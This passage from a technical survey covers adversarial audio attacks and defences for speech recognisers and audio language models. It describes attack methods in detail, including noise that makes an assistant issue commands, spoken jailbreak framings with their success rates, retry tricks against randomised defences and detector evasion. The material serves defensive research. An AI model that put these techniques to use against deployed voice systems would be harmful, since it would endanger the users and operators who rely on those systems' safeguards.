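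Raising a defence's average success rate to the power N also gives the wrong answer when the rate varies between recordings. A defence that always stops 95% of recordings and never stops the other 5% has an average p of 0.95, but retries don't help the attacker. Wang and colleagues measured how much retries help against DiffPure, the image purifier that AudioPure adapts. Accuracy under attack was 59.6% on one try and 41.7% over ten. (The paper gives these two figures the other way round, but accuracy over ten tries can't be higher than on one.) If every image had the same 59.6% chance of being classified correctly on each try, accuracy over ten tries would be 0.6%. Retries mattered for the 46.3% of images whose result depended on the random draw.

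With DiffPure, average accuracy on unattacked images was 91.0%, but only 76.6% of the images were classified correctly on every repeated try. Wang and colleagues also proved that an unbiased estimate of the risk from M tries requires testing each input at least M times. The accuracies reported for AudioPure and the error rates reported for smoothed recognisers don't measure this risk.

Retries also make the attacker's perturbation easier to design. A perturbation that works on a tenth of the random draws would look like a failure in most tests, but it would succeed at least once in 20 tries 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues' attack searches for the largest group of draws that share a weakness, instead of averaging over all of them. An evaluation that requires an attack to work on most draws may therefore overstate how loud a persistent attacker's perturbation has to be.

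### Averaging over more copies

A defence can make its answers more consistent by taking a majority vote over more noisy copies of the input. Suppose the recogniser labels a noisy copy of a keyword correctly 60% of the time. With one copy per query, the defence would almost certainly fail at least once in 20 tries. A majority vote over 100 copies is right 97% of the time, and right on all 20 tries 58% of the time. With 500 copies, it would almost never fail. But if the adversarial perturbation makes the recogniser mislabel most copies, adding copies makes the defence return a wrong answer more consistently.

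Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, saw this effect with a different image purifier. Many images whose labels varied with about 10 purified copies got consistently correct labels with about 150. They argue that a fair evaluation should use enough copies for the answer to settle, so that random variation doesn't count as a successful attack. That is reasonable for measuring the defence in principle, but a product that runs only 10 copies to save time is exposed to this variation. Olivier and Raj's smoothed recogniser used 16 copies.

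Lucas and colleagues found that averaging reduced the problem for smoothing but did not remove it. They ran a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Over repeated tries, the random version was less accurate than the fixed-seed version at every vote size, including the usual 100 copies.

### What a fixed seed gives up

Fixing the seed would not be worthwhile if it made optimised attacks much easier, so Lucas and colleagues tested this with white-box gradient attacks on random and fixed-seed versions of three image defences.

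With smoothing, the fresh-noise and fixed-noise versions became equally accurate under attack at about five noisy copies of the input. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from combining the model's answers for several points near the input, whether or not the noise is fresh. The fixed-noise version loses its certificate, however, because the proof doesn't hold for noise that the attacker knows in advance. A purifier based on another kind of generative model also performed almost equally well with and without fresh noise.

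DiffPure lost more accuracy, keeping 67% with one seed and 83% when it alternated between two, compared with 88% when fully random. Three seeds were enough to match the random version. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness survived, but with one seed the error rate nearly tripled, from 12% to 33%.

The 88% figure no longer holds under better attacks. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure using exact gradients and many random draws, and measured its accuracy at 45.8%. Fresh noise may therefore have hindered a weak attack more than it would hinder a strong one.

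The temporal dependency detector showed a similar pattern in speech. Cutting the audio at a random point helped against an attacker who had prepared for a single cut point, but not against one who had prepared for five.

Fixed randomness also makes an evaluation easier to check. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an input and test points on a regular grid within it. They then check whether a gradient attack confined to the same slice finds the same weaknesses. On an undefended image classifier, one run of the gradient attack found 92% of the vulnerable inputs that any of their methods found, and the grid found 98%. On a defence known to spoil gradients, the gradient attack found 63% and the grid found 95%, a gap that shows the gradient search was faulty.

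This check would be practical for speech. A two-dimensional slice with 51 points on each side needs 2,601 transcriptions, which take about four minutes at a tenth of a second each. The check would work best for untargeted attacks, because such a small slice will rarely contain an attacker's chosen phrase. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, and otherwise testing a fixed-seed version alongside the random one.

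### When retries are possible, and how to limit them

The pᴺ argument holds only if retries take little effort, go unnoticed and are independent. *Fully Randomized Pointers* (2024) makes a similar assumption in software security, where an attacker who can retry may get past a randomised memory defence by brute force.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives an example from data auditing. An organisation registers a private dataset of 1,000 items, and a random draw selects about a tenth for inspection. If ten items are bad, the organisation escapes detection with probability 0.35. If it can secretly register five versions and publish only the luckiest result, the probability rises to 0.88. The remedy is to allow one attempt per registered name, but then an organisation that has a genuine technical failure also fails the audit.

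An online transcription service that accepts unlimited uploads nearly meets all three conditions. A voice assistant in a kitchen is harder to attack this way, since someone may notice a strange recording being played repeatedly. Retries also make spoken jailbreaks more likely to succeed, because an audio language model that samples its words can answer the same request differently each time.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. With p = 0.95, an attacker has a 14% chance of success in three tries, compared with 64% in 20. A detector allows a stricter limit, because each failed attempt raises an alarm. This attacker would cause 19 alarms on average before succeeding, and a system that locked after the first would keep the chance of success at 5%. A vote raises no alarms, so the system would have to recognise repeated submissions in some other way.

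Lockout can also shut out honest users. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary commands, it should flag three in a row about once in every 8,000 sets of three. This assumes the errors are independent, but someone with an unfamiliar accent or a noisy kitchen may be refused every time. Limits on each device also don't protect against broadcasts. An advertisement that reaches 1,000 voice assistants gives the attacker 1,000 tries, and with p = 0.95 about 50 would succeed.

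Another remedy is to compute the seed from the recording, so that identical files always get identical noise. *ADS-C* (2026) fixes its randomness for each input to stop people from copying a classifier through its public interface. With fresh noise, an attacker could send the same query many times and average the answers to recover what the noise hides. But with fixed noise, some inputs always get the wrong answer. In speech, a wrongly flagged file would stay flagged however often its owner uploaded it.

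An attacker can also easily avoid submitting exact copies. If the seed comes from a hash, a code computed from the whole file, slightly altering one sample normally changes the seed and gives the attacker a new draw. Using the same noise for every recording prevents this, but an attacker who learns the noise can prepare for it.

Neither kind of fixed seed makes the answers repeatable when the attack is played through a loudspeaker, because background noise and small movements change the sound that reaches the microphone each time. The advantage of a fixed seed is therefore clearest for uploaded files, and nobody has measured how much of it remains over the air.

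### Robustness and invariance

A random transformation is practical only if the model still understands ordinary inputs after it. Designers often achieve this by training the model on transformed examples. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that this training weakens the defence. They call a model F invariant to a set of transformations if

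F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every transformation t in the set

If this holds for attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones, the transformation can't stop an attack, because any perturbation that fools the model without the transformation will still fool it afterwards.

They illustrate the trade-off with a classifier that receives a single number. Half the inputs come from a bell curve centred on −1 and half from one centred on +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier guesses the group from the sign of the number, and the attacker can move the number by up to 1. The defence adds random noise with a mean and standard deviation of 1. The designers then move the classifier's boundary to suit the noisy numbers, and finally take a vote over many noisy copies. These are the results, with a last column calculated from the other two:

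| Version | Correct without attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Correct both times, share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise, old boundary | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise, new boundary | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise, new boundary and vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The noise seems to add robustness, but each step that restores accuracy removes some of it. Gao and colleagues proved that this trade-off always occurs in their setting. The last column shows that even the apparent gain comes from how they measure robustness. The defence never increases the share of inputs that stay correct under attack. The noise reduces the number of inputs that are correct without an attack, so the same 50% of all inputs makes up a larger fraction of them. Gao and colleagues also attribute the observed robustness to the errors that the defence introduces.

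They found a similar trade-off in real image classifiers. In one test of BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in random order, training on transformed images raised accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) also found that a carefully tuned defence of this kind had almost no robustness once the attack used less variable gradients.

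For smoothing, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives these results on CIFAR-10 under a targeted attack:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0% | 12.3% |

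The attack became more effective after training, as the theory predicts. But at the higher noise levels, the untrained classifier's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and an attacker can't easily steer a classifier that hardly responds to its input. After training at σ = 0.50, accuracy was 71.1% and the attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time, so the trained defence still seems to provide some protection, at least against this 100-step attack. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that adaptive attacks defeated all three random defences it tested, but that more randomness made the attacker work harder.

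Many random defences were also easier to attack than earlier researchers had assumed. Gao and colleagues repeated attacks on five image defences, including the detector that checks for consistency under noise. They did not use expectation over transformation, mostly taking more or smaller steps instead, and succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases.

In Olivier and Raj's smoothing tests on speech, retraining the recogniser on noisy speech didn't remove the protection. At the lower noise level, retraining roughly halved the word error rate under a quiet untargeted attack. Targeted attacks had to be slightly louder after retraining, whereas the trade-off predicts that quieter ones would be enough.

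This is probably because training changed the recogniser itself. Targeted attacks on the retrained recogniser had to be louder even when no noise was added at query time. Training cannot improve the classifier in the one-number example, which is already the best possible, but it may make a speech recogniser rely on sturdier features of the sound. Adding noise at query time raised the required loudness further, so the retrained recogniser had not become fully invariant to noise.

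The argument applies differently to a consistency check, which needs the transcript to stay the same when ordinary speech is altered, but not when attacked speech is. That is possible in principle, and Gao and colleagues recommend looking for defences whose variability affects only adversarial inputs. But a recogniser trained to cope with noise may give the same wrong transcript for an attacked recording and its noisy copy. Developers who make recognisers more tolerant of noise, filtering and compression may therefore make these checks less sensitive, and a threshold chosen for an older recogniser may not suit its replacement.

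Gao and colleagues do see some uses for random transformations, which make attacks harder for someone who can send only a few queries. This fits the results for FAKEBOB, a black-box attack on speaker recognition. Gao and colleagues also suggest dividing a task into independent parts, so that an attack has to succeed on all of them. One of their examples is keyword spotting, where a system can recognise a keyword from separate frequency bands. Full transcription would be harder to divide, since a narrow band may not contain enough information to identify every word.

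### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten detectors for images and concluded that the properties they relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, then proved a close link between detecting an attack and recovering the right answer. Anyone with a detector that is robust to perturbations up to size ε can build a classifier that is robust up to size ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use.

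In this theorem, a robust detector labels the original input correctly. For every perturbed version within distance ε, it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search every possible input within ε/2 for one that it accepts.
3. Return the label of the accepted input.

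Suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always finds an input the detector accepts, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked version, and so at most ε from the original. The detector accepts inputs in that range only when it labels them correctly, so the answer must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

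Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust up to ε. In audio, halving the amplitude lowers the level by 6 decibels, so if computing time is ignored, allowing a defence to reject inputs raises the perturbation level it can withstand by at most about 6 decibels.

The search in step 2 is impractical for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable defence. Its main use is to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. One image detector's published results implied 75% accuracy against perturbations of size 2.9. The theorem implies that a slow classifier could then reach 75% at size 1.45, where the best known classifier managed only 30%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. This doesn't prove the claims false, since unlimited computation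 might allow better classifiers. But Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does, and notes that most of the detector papers hadn't tested adaptive attacks.

The theorem applies directly to speaker identification and keyword spotting, which have fixed labels. The proof also works for transcripts if "correct" means close enough to the true sentence, because every transcript the search can return is then close enough. The theorem has little bearing on a detector that only prevents one chosen phrase, since a recogniser that never outputs that phrase may still get everything else wrong.

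In an adaptive test, WaveGuard with mel inversion missed about 9 of 100 targeted attacks whose perturbations were 29 decibels below the speech. If it did equally well against every perturbation of that size, a slow search could recover acceptable transcripts for most recordings under any perturbation 35 decibels below the speech. Olivier and Raj's trained defence still got about 30% of words wrong at roughly that level. It is more likely that other attacks would get past WaveGuard than that such a search would work so well. Some universal perturbations had already got past it.

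Most other audio results are harder to check this way. The calculation requires the miss and false-alarm rates at a particular threshold, so an AUC alone isn't enough. The theorem also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The largest change to any one sample and the total size of the perturbation both qualify, but there may be no suitable measure for attacks that add a segment before the speech, simulate echoes or hide sound beneath louder sound. The theorem also doesn't limit a system that requests a new recording, because its decision no longer depends on the first recording alone.

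Limits proved for classifiers also don't automatically apply to an audio language model that answers questions in its own words, which is a generative task. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found that detecting attacks and correcting their effects are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks.

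## Input transformations for audio language models

An audio language model answers requests and may control other software, so an attack on it can do more harm than a wrong transcript. A sound could wake a voice assistant and make it send money, or get a model to give instructions that its safety training should block. Altering the audio before the model processes it has worked well against optimised perturbations when the attacker did not expect the change, but it does much less against spoken jailbreaks.

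### Adversarial noise played to Qwen2-Audio

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, studied background noise designed to control the assistant on a bystander's phone. They had full access to the model they attacked, Qwen2-Audio. When given to the model as digital files, their noises made it output phrases such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" in every trial. A noise designed to survive playback also made it output "Hey Qwen" every time when played aloud on a laptop and recorded on a phone.

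They then tried three changes that the attack was not designed to withstand. The first altered the sampling rate. The second was spectral noise reduction, which estimates the background noise level at each frequency and turns down whatever falls below it. The third was EnCodec, a neural codec of the kind used to detect attacks on speaker verification. The table shows how often "Hey Qwen" still appeared.

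| Change to the sound | Digital file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate × 0.8 or × 1.2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 0.4, × 0.6 or × 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25%, 50% or 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits a second | 0% | 0% |

EnCodec stopped the attack at every setting except the one that preserves the most detail, where the attack worked from the digital file but not from the phone recording. This fits the WaveGuard results, where the transformations that kept only a rough description of the speech were the hardest to defeat. The phone recording probably failed because the loudspeaker and microphone had already weakened the perturbation.

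The percentages come from ten outputs for each version of a single noise, so they are weak evidence of how often these defences would stop other noises. Sadasivan and colleagues did not measure how the same changes affect ordinary requests. A consistency check could use the fact that "Hey Qwen" appears before EnCodec and disappears after it, but choosing a threshold or estimating the false alarm rate would require tests on ordinary speech.

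The researchers also did not test an attack designed with knowledge of EnCodec. They did test one against a simpler change, a shift in time. Noise optimised without time shifts failed once they shifted it, but noise optimised over a range of shifts kept working. They expect attackers to get past the other changes in the same way. EnCodec is a neural network with public weights, so attackers could use its gradients, as they did with the diffusion purifiers for images.

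In their 2025 preprint, Sadasivan and colleagues stated that simple changes to the sound can counter these attacks in the real world. In the version published at EACL in 2026, they say only that the changes can partially counter them, assuming the attacker is unaware of the defence. A written instruction to ignore background noise gave no protection, as "Hey Qwen" still appeared in every trial.

### Random noise and the SpeechGuard tests

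Adding random noise takes less computation than running a codec. In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) added noise once to each recording and ran the model once, which amounts to randomised smoothing without the vote. They tested four audio language models built at Amazon and trained to refuse harmful requests, using 180 harmful questions read aloud by 15 people and recorded at two sampling rates.

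Without added noise, white-box attackers got a harmful and relevant answer to 90% to 94% of the questions that each model had handled safely before the attack. The average perturbation was 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, or less than a thousandth of its amplitude. Random noise 60 decibels below the speech cut the success rate to between 3% and 8%, and noise 30 decibels below cut it to about 2% or less. Many of the remaining successes may not have been due to the attack, because random noise with no adversarial perturbation led to harmful answers to 0.3% to 7.3% of the questions when Peri and colleagues counted any success in three tries.

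The attack in these tests was fragile because it stopped as soon as the model gave a harmful answer. Several of the transformations tested on speaker recognition blocked attacks that stopped once they succeeded, but failed against attacks that continued after succeeding.

Peri and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the noise. This attacker could still succeed, but less often and only with a much louder perturbation, which they say made the attack easier to notice. That may be true, but the original perturbations were so quiet that people in the room might still not notice a much louder one. A perturbation 62 decibels below the speech would still be 32 below after a 30-decibel increase, and Olivier and Raj considered anything more than 20 to 25 decibels below the speech hard to hear.

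The noise appears to affect ordinary users little. Peri and colleagues found no significant loss of helpfulness on 100 harmless spoken questions, as judged by another language model. Olivier and Raj's smoothing used far louder noise and clearly made transcripts worse.

### Spoken jailbreaks

A spoken jailbreak relies on its words. Adding noise or applying a codec is meant to preserve those words, so a consistency check may not flag the attack.

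Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared five kinds of jailbreak on ten open models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests converted to speech:

- **Explicit jailbreak wording** openly pressures the model to comply.
- **Narrative framing** places the request in a role-playing scenario.
- **Content dilution** surrounds the request with harmless material.
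- **Repeated acoustic variation** tries 20 deliveries of the request, with different accents, emotions or languages, and succeeds if any one works.
- **Repeated signal variation** does the same with 20 edited versions of a recording.

They tested two defences. VoiceShield is a classifier that screens each recording before the model receives it. The other is a defensive prompt, a written safety instruction given to the model. These are the average success rates, with the time needed to prepare and run each attack on an undefended model:

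| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 s |
| Explicit jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 s |
| Narrative framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 s |
| Content dilution | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 s |
| Repeated acoustic variation | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 s |
| Repeated signal variation | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 s |

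Acoustic variation succeeded most often, but it took 75 seconds and up to 20 queries. Narrative framing succeeded almost as often and took one query and 12 seconds, so limiting the number of attempts would not stop it.

VoiceShield stopped almost all attacks that used explicit jailbreak wording, and caught them more reliably than plain harmful requests. It more than halved the success rate of narrative framing but barely affected that of content dilution or acoustic variation. The defensive prompt cut the success rate of every attack, including acoustic variation, to below 10%, but the models then refused 46% of the harmless requests, compared with 31% with VoiceShield. Even with no defence they refused 17%, so many of the harmless requests were probably borderline, and the models might refuse fewer everyday requests.

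Neither defence queries the model a second time, but the results suggest that a second query might help against acoustic variation, which depends on how someone speaks the request. The same words fail in many other deliveries. If a system repeated the request in a neutral voice or as text, the model might refuse, and the differing responses would reveal the attack. Feng and colleagues did not test this.

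The reported response times exclude the time to prepare the speech. For requests that all ten models refused, the average was 2.8 seconds without a defence, 2.0 with VoiceShield and 2.4 with the defensive prompt. For requests that all ten answered, the averages were 6.3, 6.6 and 4.5 seconds. VoiceShield takes 0.14 seconds to run, and it saved time on refused requests because it blocked 46% of them before they reached the model. The 4.5-second average is weak evidence that the prompt speeds up answers, because all ten models still answered only two requests with the prompt in place.

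These times include the time the judge took to score each answer. Without a defence, the models alone took 5.4 seconds on average to answer a request. Running one altered copy after the original would roughly double the wait, whereas VoiceShield adds almost no delay. A check that only tests whether the model refuses the copy could stop after the first few words of the answer and save most of the added time.

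### Defences borrowed from text and image models

In *JALMBench*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison, with 12 models and eight attacks. Two of the models, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were commercial and have since been superseded. The study tested five defences taken from work on text and images. Three were written instructions to the model, and two were filters that blocked harmful answers.

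Averaged over the eight attacks and plain harmful requests, the success rate was 53.7% without a defence. The best instruction, AdaShield, lowered it to 34.1%, and the best filter, LLaMA-Guard, lowered it to 35.7%. LLaMA-Guard cut harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 21.5% to 0.4%, but the strongest attack, AdvWave, still succeeded 81% of the time. AdvWave succeeded 76% of the time against AdaShield, which also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions by up to 6.3%. The filters had little effect on accuracy.

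Among attacks that rely on many attempts, those that still got past LLaMA-Guard needed on average 119% more attempts than without it, and those that got past AdaShield needed 64% more. The extra attempts only delay an attacker with an unlimited account, but they matter more if the service limits attempts.

None of the five defences alters the audio, so these results are only indirect evidence about input transformations. In this benchmark, AdvWave also works by rewording the request, and filtering the audio would leave the new wording in place.

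Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, looked at jailbreaks designed for audio models and also considered defences from older audio research. They report that defences carried over from either field are largely ineffective. Their own defence adds a fixed, trained signal to every input, which is meant to trigger the refusals the model has already learned. They chose where to put it in three steps:

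1. For each frequency band, they measured how strongly a change would push the model towards refusing jailbreaks.
2. They measured how strongly the same band affects the transcription of ordinary speech.
3. They added the signal only to the bands where the ratio of the two effects was highest.

On Qwen2-Audio, the defence lowered the success rate of AdvWave to 3.1% and of another recent attack to 0.5%. The average success rate over four models was 4.6%. The defence needs no extra query and adds almost no delay, and Jin, Cao and colleagues report strong robustness against adaptive attacks.

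A later test by other researchers found no such benefit. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, retrained ALMGuard on their own data and ran it on Qwen2-Audio with three sets of mostly spoken jailbreaks. They also tried transcribing the sound with Whisper first. The table shows the share of unsafe answers and the change in refusals of harmless requests, in percentage points:

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
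|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 16.7% | 42.5% | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.1% | 22.7% | 43.6% | +12.0 |
| Whisper transcription first | 12.2% | 31.1% | 3.2% | +1.4 |
| AEGIS | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% | +5.3 |

In tests by Liao, Chiu and colleagues, ALMGuard made no difference on two sets and made results worse on the third. These results and those of ALMGuard's designers can both be right if the added signal triggers refusals mainly for the kinds of attack in its original training data. But the testers had a competing method of their own, and retraining may have weakened ALMGuard.

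The Whisper result is relevant to requery because a transcript removes the accent, the tone of voice and any perturbation that doesn't change the words. Transcription almost eliminated unsafe answers on SACRED-Bench, where several speakers hold a conversation, but nearly doubled them on the JALMBench recordings, which vary the voice and language or obscure the request. Whisper may have clarified some requests that the model would otherwise have misunderstood. A system that compared the model's answers to the audio and the transcript might detect both effects, but it would need a rule for which answer to trust.

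AEGIS is based on a finding that helps explain why altering the sound does so little here. Liao, Chiu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal state of each layer of a model. In the middle and later layers, the classifiers became better at telling successful jailbreaks from harmless requests, yet the model's probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero. If the model already represents the harm and answers anyway, the failure comes after it has processed the sound, and cleaning the audio won't correct it. However, the harmful and harmless recordings came from different collections, so the classifiers may have learned other differences between them.

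AEGIS uses a small network to estimate risk from a middle layer of the model. When the risk is high, it adjusts later layers to promote refusal. Across six models, it reduced unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4%, or to 2.6% on benchmarks held out of training. Its designers did not test it against attackers who knew about the defence.

### When an altered copy undoes a refusal

Repeated signal variation uses changes in tempo, added noise, echo and compression, much the same operations that defenders use. In Feng and colleagues' tests, 20 such edits raised the success rate of a plain harmful request from 7% to 22%. Peng and colleagues used up to 600 edits and measured a rise in success rate from 21.5% to 54.2% across their 12 models. A defensive transformation can therefore occasionally turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

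SpeechGPT, an older public model, was especially prone to giving harmful answers when noise was added. With random noise 60 decibels below the speech, it gave a harmful answer within three tries to 22% of the 158 recordings it had previously handled safely. The same noise level nearly stopped the attacks on Amazon's own models. Adding noise is therefore a sensible defence only for a model that reliably keeps refusing harmful requests when noise is present.

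*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence that shifts a model's internal state towards refusal, reports what looks like the opposite result. Spoken jailbreaks succeeded against the undefended Qwen2-Audio 51.6% of the time, but 24% and 27% of the time after two kinds of change to the signal. The paper attributes the drop to the speech becoming harder to understand. Changes that work this way will also make honest requests harder to understand. The two results are compatible, because a single altered copy can make a jailbreak less likely to work, while trying 20 copies and keeping the best makes it more likely.

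A system that answers from an altered copy can preserve the model's refusals by refusing whenever the model refuses any version, including the original. However, it will also refuse more harmless requests. If the model refused each of two versions of a harmless request independently 17% of the time, the combined rate would be 31%, about the same as with VoiceShield. In practice the two decisions would usually agree, so the increase should be smaller.

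### Querying the model several times

Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SmoothGuard*, describe a defence for models that take images or sound, and their method deals with the problem that ten good answers may all be worded differently:

1. Make nine copies of the input with fresh random noise, and keep the original as a tenth.
2. Get an answer to each.
3. Convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
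4. Sort the ten vectors into two groups, and discard the smaller group.
5. Return the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

The evaluation of this defence used only images. Against an adversarial image made in advance, the defence reduced harmful answers from 41.4% to 23.5% on one model and from 3.5% to 1.8% on another, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. The evaluation did not include an attacker who knew about the defence.

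The settings would need adjusting before use on audio. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which is twice the amplitude of typical speech on the usual audio scale. At the speed Feng and colleagues measured, generating ten answers one after another would take about 54 seconds. If a spoken jailbreak works on most of the copies, the larger group of answers will be the harmful ones.

Feng and colleagues also surveyed published defences, including SpeechGuard, SmoothGuard and ALMGuard, which alter the incoming sound. Of these, only SmoothGuard queries the model more than once. The latent smoothing method for full-duplex assistants, from September 2026, is closer to what a voice product would need because it was designed for speech.

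Asking the model again without changing the audio is unlikely to help. Chen and colleagues, who disguised their perturbations as room echo, set the randomness of Voxtral-Mini's word choice to almost twice the default. The attack still produced the intended misbehaviour more than 60% of the time, so several answers to the same recording would mostly agree.

They also requeried the model without the audio, asking it to check its own answer against the user's request. This caught 28% of the attacks and falsely flagged 4% of ordinary requests. It worked best when the answer was openly malicious. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or ignore the audio, because those answers look like ordinary refusals.

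Checking the model's attention worked much better and didn't require a second answer. Attention weights measure how strongly each part of the output draws on each part of the input, and the attacks shifted attention from the user's request to the adversarial sound. A classifier trained to detect this shift caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attackers reduced their influence on attention to avoid detection, the classifier caught only 69%, and 90% of its alarms were correct. This change lowered the attackers' success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

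## Distributional Requery Guard, which asks the user to speak again

Interference can destroy speech so that altering copies of the recording won't recover it, but a new recording may still contain it. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a defence based on this idea, Distributional Requery Guard (DRG). DRG raised the average accuracy of six audio language models under attack from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was free of interference.

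The attack is untargeted and adds a fixed signal at 5 to 20 hertz, below the normal range of human hearing, while the user speaks. On a scale from 1 (imperceptible) to 7 (highly noticeable), 112 listeners rated recordings with the signal 1.33 on average, and recordings with nothing added 1.17. The largest drop in accuracy was from 75% to 8%, for StepAudio2 Mini on RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech. On MMAU, a set of multiple-choice questions about speech, sounds and music, the average drop was 13 percentage points.

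### How the guard works

"Distributional" refers to how a recording's sound is spread over frequencies. DRG does not analyse the distribution of the model's outputs, and unlike WaveGuard, it never compares two transcripts.

The designers prepare the detector in advance:

1. They measure how strong each frequency is over the whole of a training recording and divide by the total. This gives a list of shares that add up to 1.
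2. They do this for 100 clean recordings and 100 with interference. A standard clustering method, k-means, sorts the 200 lists into two groups, and the average of each group is its centre.
3. They label the group with the larger share of sound at 5 to 20 hertz as interference.

When someone speaks to the device, the system takes these steps:

4. It calculates the shares for the new recording and finds the nearer of the two centres.
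5. If the clean centre is nearer, the model answers as usual.
6. If the interference centre is nearer, the system asks the user to repeat the request. It then gives the model both recordings and tells it to rely only on what it can make out clearly in each and what matches between them.

Dividing by the total keeps volume from affecting the test. Choosing the nearer centre amounts to setting a fixed threshold halfway between the two centres. In a simplified example, if low frequencies make up 2% of the sound at the clean centre and 90% at the interference centre, the threshold is 46%. The method has no setting for moving this threshold, so a designer who wanted fewer false alarms would have to add one.

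The model itself compares the two recordings within a single answer. The system does not calculate how much they disagree and has no rule for refusing to act when they conflict.

### How well it detects the interference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision (how many alarms were real) and recall (how many attacks were caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

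The table gives the F1 score for each combination of training and test recordings. The number in brackets is false alarms per 100 clean recordings, calculated from the published scores. CoVoST 2 is a speech translation dataset.

| Training recordings | MMAU | LibriSpeech | CoVoST 2 | RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 96.1% (7) | 96.6% (7) | 93.9% (13) | 74.4% (69) |
| CoVoST 2 | 89.1% (12) | 88.5% (16) | 87.7% (14) | 75.2% (66) |
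| Mixed | 99.0% (1) | 97.5% (2) | 98.5% (0) | 89.7% (23) |

The published results for training on CoVoST 2 contain an error. Recall is identical to precision on all four test sets, so F1 should equal both, but on MMAU precision and recall are 88.24% while F1 is 89.11%. The recalls calculated from precision and F1 are 90%, 92%, 89% and 100%, so someone probably copied the precision row by mistake. The false-alarm counts above use the corrected values.

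With mixed training data, the detector made very few errors on three of the four test sets. It did much worse on the fourth, RAVDESS, which contains emotional speech. When the training recordings came from only one other collection, precision on RAVDESS was about 60%, and the detector flagged about two thirds of the clean recordings. With mixed training data, it still flagged 23 of 100 clean recordings.

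A likely reason is that the detector measures shares of the total sound. In a short clip with long pauses, faint rumble from the room or the microphone can make up a large share. The detection test used only clean and attacked recordings, so it didn't measure how often wind, traffic or a hand on the microphone would trigger a request to repeat.

### How much a second recording restores

The averages of 28.5% and 46.1% appear to cover MMAU's speech questions and RAVDESS, since the published scores under attack for those two sets average exactly 28.5%. Their average without an attack is 53.6%, so DRG recovered 17.6 of the 25.1 points lost, or about 70%.

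It might work better to discard the flagged recording and use only the second one. If the second recording is clean, this simpler rule should score about 53.6%, because the model would receive ordinary audio. Keeping the first recording could help if the user leaves out a word the second time, but it also gives the model damaged speech to interpret. The evaluation compares DRG with three ways of cleaning the sound, but not with this simpler rule.

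When the interference continued into the second recording, accuracy was still higher than without a defence, but the gain was smaller. Persistent interference may well be the more common case, since asking the user to repeat doesn't stop the device causing it. The user can't hear the interference, so they have no reason to move away. Running the detector on the second recording too would take almost no computing and would show whether the interference remained. If it did, the system could suggest another room or another device.

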